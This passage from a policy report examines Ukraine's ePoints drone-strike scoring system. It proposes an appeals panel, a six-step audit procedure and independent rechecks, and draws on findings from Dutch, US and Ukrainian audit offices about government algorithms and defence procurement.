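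A commander who lost his post over a low ePoints ranking would have much the same complaint as Houston's teachers, though military law usually gives officers less protection against removal.

### Can a Ukrainian unit appeal?

The Ukrainian government has publicly described how a unit submits a claim and spends its points under ePoints, but not whether the unit can appeal when an analyst rejects a claim, who would decide the appeal or how long that would take. No public source establishes a formal right of appeal or a deadline, though the Cabinet resolution or an internal order may contain a procedure. Commanders can presumably complain through the chain of command, as in any army.

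Scores can change after a decision. One brigade lost 300 points after its neighbours complained, and drone commanders have secured an increase in the points value of an infantryman. These episodes show that influential people can reopen a result or change the rule, but they give little indication of whether a small unit could regain credit it had lost for one tank.

Ukraine already has most of what an appeal would need. The videos are in DELTA, so a second analyst could watch the same footage without knowing what the first decided. If the unit's second video is missing, a neighbour's drone may have filmed the strike. Any other unit that stands to lose the credit should have a chance to respond.

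Independence is the harder problem, because a unit that appealed to Brave1 would be asking it to overturn its own rejection of the claim. A small panel of officers from outside Brave1 and the competing units would look more impartial, and it would know more about combat than a civilian court.

Such a panel might need only three or four full-time staff. If analysts rejected 10% of claims and units appealed against one rejection in ten, the 200,218 hits confirmed in June 2026 would imply about 2,200 appeals a month, or some 560 hours of work at 15 minutes each. The rejection and appeal rates are guesses, and units would appeal more often if appeals carried no penalty. The ministry could limit this by capping the number of appeals each unit may lose in a month. If the panel ruled within five days, a unit that won could still order its drones in time for the same month's fighting.

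## Auditing the whole system

An appeal can correct one unit's score, but it cannot show that the points table favours the wrong work or that analysts have accepted thousands of false claims nobody challenged. Finding such errors takes an audit, in which outsiders examine the rules, evidence and results together. A national audit office, which checks how a government spends its money, usually does this. Several have learned to examine software, and Ukraine's has looked closely at how the state buys drones. But no public source shows that anyone outside the programme has audited the ePoints scoring.

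### An audit in six steps

| Step | Records needed | Finding that should stop or suspend the system |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Collect every dated version of the rules | Points tables, allocation rules, definitions and software versions, and who approved each | Nobody can establish which rule applied on a given date, or someone changed a value without authority |
| 2. Recalculate a sample of scores | Original videos, analysts' decisions, competing claims | Errors above a limit fixed in advance, or no evidence for many claims |
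| 3. Trace points to orders and deliveries | Points accounts, orders, contracts, delivery notes, payments, stock and loss reports | Points that no accepted claim explains, or equipment that nobody can find |
| 4. Rerun the allocation with other plausible weights | Each unit's confirmed results, the budget, the reasons for each value | Shares that depend heavily on a value nobody can justify |
| 5. Look for harm outside the metric | Flight logs, lost supply vehicles, Ukrainian casualties, reports of harm to civilians | A pattern of unlawful attacks, or an unpaid task that fails where units chase points |
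| 6. Report to a body that can order a change | Recommendations, replies, deadlines, proof of each change | A serious fault still in place after the deadline |

If the system had applied the September 2025 rise from 6 to 12 points per soldier to August strikes that units uploaded late, 1,000 such strikes, each hitting one soldier, would have earned 6,000 points too many, worth about UAH 33 million at 2026 values. Auditors could discover this only by comparing the date of each strike with the start date of each points table. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for Congress, consulted experts for its guidance on AI. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2021), they wanted outside assessors to receive change logs, test results and a copy of the code.

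In the second step, auditors draw one random sample of accepted claims and another of rejected ones, then score each claim again without seeing the first decision. They should count the errors in points as well as in claims. Suppose they disagree with 20 of 400 accepted claims. In 12 of these, an analyst scored a damaged tank as destroyed, which added 20 points each time. Six are duplicate claims for a soldier already counted as killed, worth 12 points each, and two are captures without a prisoner, worth 120 each. The error rate is 5% of claims, but the two false captures added as many undeserved points as all 12 tanks. The error limit for suspension has to be fixed before anyone knows the result, because officials who know it will probably find reasons to accept it.

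The third step is ordinary bookkeeping. For each unit,

opening balance + points earned − points spent − points cancelled = closing balance.

A unit that starts with 3,000 points, earns 1,200, spends 2,500 and loses 100 after a recheck should have 1,600. If the marketplace shows 1,900, then 300 points, or about UAH 1.6 million of equipment, are unexplained. Auditors should also work backwards by picking drones in a unit's store and looking for the orders and points used to buy them.

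Auditors also need to check what happens to equipment after delivery. UNN's *Unit commander exposed in a 15-million scheme involving drones* reports that Ukrainian prosecutors allege a unit commander wrote off drones from the state's Army of Drones project as lost and, with two civilians, sold them online between November 2024 and March 2026. The army had already received these drones, so the delivery papers in such a case could be perfect. Comparing reported losses with flight logs would be more likely to expose the scheme.

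In the earlier example, two units changed places when the value of a casualty doubled. Auditors could extend that test to a whole army by rerunning one month's allocation 1,000 times, each time choosing every value at random between half and twice the official one. If a brigade gets between 1.9% and 2.1% of the budget in nearly every run, disputes about the values hardly affect it. If its share varies from 0.5% to 3%, its equipment depends largely on the opinion of whoever set the values, and the auditors should ask for the reasons in writing. The test keeps the month's results fixed, but crews would have chosen other targets under other values, so the reruns cannot show which values would have produced the better defence.

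For the fifth step, the auditors need records from people who earn no points, such as supply officers, medics and investigators. If there is a suspected pattern of strikes on surrendering soldiers, the reward for those strikes should be suspended at once, before anyone knows how common the pattern is. The rest of the programme may be able to continue, because the auditors can recommend freezing only one row of the table or one unit's account.

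Stopping a whole system can itself do harm. When the Dutch Social Insurance Bank, a public body that pays pensions and benefits, stopped using an algorithm for certain care budgets, its staff had more manual work and received fewer warnings of possible misuse. The harm to a brigade under attack would be more serious. Before recommending suspension, auditors should therefore check that the ministry has a fallback, such as the previous quarter's shares or the guaranteed monthly minimum of drones.

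Auditors usually cannot order changes themselves, and even an accurate report may change nothing if it goes only to the ministry running the system. For ePoints, the obvious recipient is the Cabinet of Ministers, which adopted the resolution behind the programme.

### What national audit offices have done

The Dutch example comes from the Netherlands Court of Audit's *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022). The government had no list of basic requirements for algorithms, so the Court had written one in 2021 with the help of many public bodies. The requirements cover governance, privacy, the model and its data, and general IT controls such as passwords and access rights. The Court then chose nine algorithms in current use, looking for large effects on citizens or businesses, a high risk of careless use, and a mix of types and policy areas.

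In the Netherlands Court of Audit's *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022), only three of the nine algorithms met all the requirements. One matched traffic fines to number plates, another checked benefit payments, and the third helped decide whether people were medically fit to drive. The third shows that a system can meet the requirements even when it helps make serious decisions.

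Many of the failures were basic. Six of the nine organisations did not know which of their staff had access to the algorithm and its data. In a points system, that would be like not knowing who can edit a unit's balance. The migration directorate and the National Office for Identity Data had outsourced their algorithms without agreeing who was responsible for what. The identity office also could not check for itself whether its software assessed passport photographs correctly. The police did not check for bias in the system they used to forecast where and when incidents were likely, despite the risk of a feedback loop.

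The minister responsible for digital government promised to deal with the faults. But the Court found the response of the police and the migration service "particularly worrying", because it seemed to conflict with her plans. The Court could ask the responsible minister to intervene but had no power to switch off the software.

The Court has continued this work every year since, as two of its auditors, van Noordt and Meijer-van Leijsen, describe in *Experiences on Auditing Algorithms and Artificial Intelligence in the Dutch Government*. For each safeguard, or control, the auditors read documents and interview staff to decide whether it is effective, partly effective or ineffective. They then rate the remaining risk as low, medium or high. An ineffective control means a high risk unless the context or some other measure reduces it. Finally, they decide whether the algorithm complies and whether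 any fault is serious enough to raise formally with the minister.

The same method could work for ePoints. The two-video rule is probably a partly effective control, since it makes inventing a strike difficult but did not prevent one brigade's errors in 2024. Letting neighbouring units see the claims lowers the risk further. Neither measure covers attacks that nobody submits, so the risk there stays high.

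Van Noordt and Meijer-van Leijsen report that audited bodies took privacy more seriously and greatly improved their documentation. The two researchers are judging their own office's influence. Thorough audits of nine systems had not made risk assessment routine elsewhere by 2024, when the Court counted 433 AI systems that the Dutch government was using or had tested. DutchNews' *Government use of AI unregulated and open to risk* (2024) reports that officials had not properly assessed the risks of about half of them and had listed only 5% in the public register.

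The Dutch requirements apply to simple rules as well as machine learning, so they suit a points table. The audit offices of Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the United Kingdom wrote a joint guide, *Auditing Machine Learning Algorithms*, in 2020 and updated it in 2023. It includes a catalogue of audit questions. Norway's audit office, Riksrevisjonen, drew on both the guide and the Dutch requirements for its *Framework for the assessment of responsible AI*, whose questions include whether an organisation reassesses risks at fixed intervals. An auditor of ePoints would need questions about both simple rules and machine learning if image-recognition software began checking the videos that earn points.

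A newer catalogue, which Brazil also helped to write, also covers the period after launch. *AI auditing tool*, a page by Britain's National Audit Office, lists change control and monitoring in live operation among its subjects, alongside data, development and testing. Change control and monitoring matter for a points system because officials can revise its table many times after a successful test.

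GAO's guidance has four parts: governance, data, performance and monitoring. For each recommended practice, it lists questions for auditors to ask and kinds of evidence to collect. One practice is to set the conditions for expanding a system beyond its current use. When Ukraine added snipers and helicopters to ePoints in March 2026, an auditor following GAO would have asked what evidence from drone units justified the expansion, and whether a sniper's kill could be verified as well as a drone's.

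All of this is guidance, which does not show that auditors have used it. In 2026 twelve European audit offices completed a parallel audit of AI. SAI Israel (2026), the Israeli audit office that coordinated it, says it examined how well prepared governments were. It did not test individual algorithms. The National Audit Office of Lithuania's *International audit* (2026) names a shortage of specialists and unresolved security issues as the main obstacles to governments' plans. Audit offices may well have the same shortage, since they need to hire some of the same people.

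### What Ukraine's auditors have examined

Ukraine's national audit office, the Accounting Chamber, approved four relevant reports between December 2025 and August 2026.

| Report | Bodies audited | Period | What the public can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence innovation, December 2025 | Digital ministry and its innovation fund | 2024 to June 2025 | Conclusions and recommendations |
| Drone procurement, March 2026 | Defence ministry, Defence Procurement Agency, General Staff, Logistics Forces Command | 2024, some matters to June 2025 | A short notice |
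| Digital ministry's accounts, June 2026 | Digital ministry | 2025 | The report |
| Arms procurement, August 2026 | Defence ministry, Defence Procurement Agency, General Staff, border guard | 2025, some contracts from 2024 | A short notice |

The Accounting Chamber of Ukraine's *Інформаційне повідомлення про виконання рішення Рахункової палати від 06.03.2026 № 8-1* (2026) reports that the drone audit found shortcomings and breaches worth more than UAH 77 billion (about $1.75 billion). That sum includes failures to follow the rules, so it is not a measure of money stolen or lost. The state had not fully funded the army's need for drones. More than half of the contracts with Ukrainian manufacturers broke procurement law, some prices rose, deliveries came late, and officials failed to charge some of the penalties that suppliers owed. During the audit the Defence Procurement Agency paid UAH 152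 million in penalties into the state budget.

The Chamber also wanted clearer rules for working out how many drones the army needs, deciding which to buy first and, apparently, distributing them. The notice does not mention ePoints, but this is the part most closely related to it.

The audit probably did not examine the scoring in either version. The current version began in August 2025, after the audited period. The first version fell within that period, but the four audited bodies did not include the State Special Communications Service, which ran part of it, or the digital ministry.

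The August audit covered much more money. The Accounting Chamber of Ukraine's *Procurement and Development of Weapons and Military Equipment in 2024–2025* (2026) reports almost UAH 350 billion (about $8 billion) in breaches. The state made almost UAH 580 billion of its UAH 614 billion in purchases, or 94%, without competition. On 1 January 2026 suppliers owed goods or money worth UAH 367 billion under state contracts, of which UAH 66 billion was overdue. The Chamber reports that the overdue sum fell by UAH 62 billion over the next six months. Courts often awarded the state less than it claimed, cutting penalties by UAH 5.9 billion, about two thirds.

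The audit period includes the first five months of ePoints orders on Brave1 Market, and the Defence Procurement Agency signs the contracts for those orders. The auditors could therefore have checked some of the deliveries and payments, but they may have seen few, because units had ordered only UAH 8.5 billion worth of goods by early December, equal to 1.4% of all purchases in the audit. Brave1 was not among the audited bodies, and the public notice doesn't mention points or verification.

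The December report covered Brave1, but only its grants to inventors. Between January 2024 and June 2025 the innovation fund financed 437 Brave1 grant contracts worth UAH 745 million. The Accounting Chamber found that some of the resulting drones, robots and radios were already in combat use. It also found that no law defined Brave1 or the limits of its role, and that the official indicators measured how much money the fund had spent rather than what the projects achieved. Experts scored the applications, but the fund's supervisory board could ignore their scores and refuse funding without giving a reason.

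A score offers little protection from favouritism if a board may ignore it without explanation, which is the opposite danger from that of an automatic rule. The Accounting Chamber of Ukraine asked the fund to make the board justify any rejection of a higher-scoring project. The Chamber reports that by May 2026 the fund had changed its rules to guarantee applications a fuller hearing. This suggests that a published audit can change how a scoring system works, at least when the system distributes grants.

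The Accounting Chamber's audit of the digital ministry's accounts was mostly about the recorded value of software and other assets. It ended in a qualified opinion, meaning the accounts were reliable except for specified errors.

A second institution, the State Audit Service, works under the government and looks for misspent money. During a corruption scandal in 2025, the government ordered it to inspect 92 defence organisations, including the Defence Procurement Agency. The service's head, Alla Basalaieva, told Glavcom that inspectors had finished 16 of these inspections by May 2026 and that UAH 7.3 billion had returned to the budget between March and May. She described inflated costs, overpayments and advances, but did not mention checking scores.

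Parliament's defence committee considered the drone report on 25 March 2026, 19 days after the Chamber approved it, and supported every recommendation. The committee must now approve the general uses of the tax money that funds ePoints. It could make that approval depend on an outside check of the scoring, but there is no public sign that it has done so.

The Chamber is short of members. When it approved the drone report, parliament had filled only 5 of the Chamber's 11 seats, according to the minutes of the meeting. Appointing more members would not give it people who can tell a burnt-out tank from a damaged one, but it could borrow such people from the army.

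As far as anyone outside can tell, these audits did not carry out the first, second, fourth or fifth steps of the procedure. The secret reports may contain parts of the third.

### What has to stay secret

Russia would benefit from knowing where Ukrainian units are, how many drones each one has, which frequencies the drones use and where the analysts work. Uncut footage can reveal much of this, as well as the faces of prisoners and the dead. It is less obvious that the current points table should be secret. Russia could learn from it which targets Ukraine wants most, but ministers have already announced several of those priorities.

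People with security clearance can still carry out an audit. The Chamber examined classified procurement and sent its secret report to the president, the Cabinet, parliament and the Prosecutor General's Office. It seems to keep few reports entirely secret. According to a progress report published by Ukraine's anti-corruption agency, the NACP, the Chamber approved 18 reports in the first half of 2026 and put 17 on its website.

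*Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) defines a system as auditable if outsiders can evaluate it against set standards, which requires documents, traceable data and access to logs. A system can meet this definition without being transparent to the public. Houston's teacher scoring system was neither auditable nor transparent.

The public has to trust auditors with security clearance, but would need to trust them less if the ministry published the points table after a delay. Ivan Havryliuk, a Ukrainian defence official quoted by Odessa Journal, said that technical requirements for drones change every one to three months. Russia would therefore learn little about current equipment from a year-old table. The table could still reveal lasting priorities, so the ministry might withhold a few rows for longer.

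Delay also makes an audit less useful to the army. The Chamber's March 2026 report covered a period that ended in June 2025, and officials had doubled the points for soldiers in the meantime. A full annual audit would need to be supplemented by a small monthly recheck that produces results while the same points table is still in use.

The ministry could publish aggregate error rates almost immediately. For example, it could report that "outside reviewers rechecked 600 of the 540,000 hits confirmed this quarter and disagreed with 4%." It should also state how the reviewers chose the sample, what they counted as an error and how many points the errors were worth. A national figure for three months would reveal almost nothing to Russia, although a rate for one brigade in one week might show where fighting had been confused. An aggregate error rate would be much safer to publish than the unit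 rankings that the ministry already releases.

The Chamber's notice on arms purchases is a useful precedent. It contains about a dozen figures from an audit whose full text is a state secret, so a similar notice on ePoints could include at least an error rate.

### One ministry in several roles

The defence ministry announces the points values, publishes the rankings and reports the programme's success. Brave1 confirms the strikes and runs the shop. A high total makes both look effective, and a strict analyst lowers it. This incentive can inflate the total without anyone lying, if officials investigate a sudden fall in confirmed hits more eagerly than a sudden rise.

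The December 2025 audit shows how the incentive can affect an announcement. ArmyInform's *Accounting Chamber* (2025) reports that Mykhailo Fedorov, whose ministry the Chamber had just audited, said the audit report had shown that the Brave1 grant programme "has proven its effectiveness". He was right that the auditors had found equipment in combat use, but his claim is hard to reconcile with their finding that unclear targets and incomplete reporting made it difficult to assess what the money had achieved.

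There is still a serious case for keeping the work together. According to Havryliuk, several months often pass between a General Staff request for drones and their delivery, while a unit that orders directly waits about two weeks. A points table also has to keep up with changes at the front. Analysts who watch thousands of strikes a day may be the first to see that Russian soldiers have started arriving on motorcycles, and they can tell whoever sets the values that afternoon. If every change needed the consent of three institutions, the values would often be out of date.

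Separating verification can also go wrong. It failed in December 2024 after a reorganisation left it unclear whom the analysts answered to, and moving it to yet another body during the war could repeat that mistake. The General Staff would not be a neutral verifier either, because it answers for the results of the units being scored.

It would be safer to have a few reviewers with security clearance, from outside both the ministry and Brave1, recheck a sample of claims. The ministry would still set values quickly, and Brave1 would still confirm strikes within its usual time. Each month the reviewers would draw 600 claims at random, including rejected ones, and score them again. At 15 minutes a claim, this would take 150 hours, about one person's full-time work for the month, or twice that if two people watched each video. No unit would wait longer for its drones, because the recheck would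 happen after the points had arrived.

The reviewers would need three protections that Ukraine's published rules do not mention. They should draw the sample from the DELTA database themselves, because the ministry can pick favourable files if it makes the selection. Their pay and promotion should not depend on the ministry or any ranked unit. They should also be able to send the error rate directly to the Cabinet and parliament's defence committee on a fixed date, before the ministry announces the month's hits.
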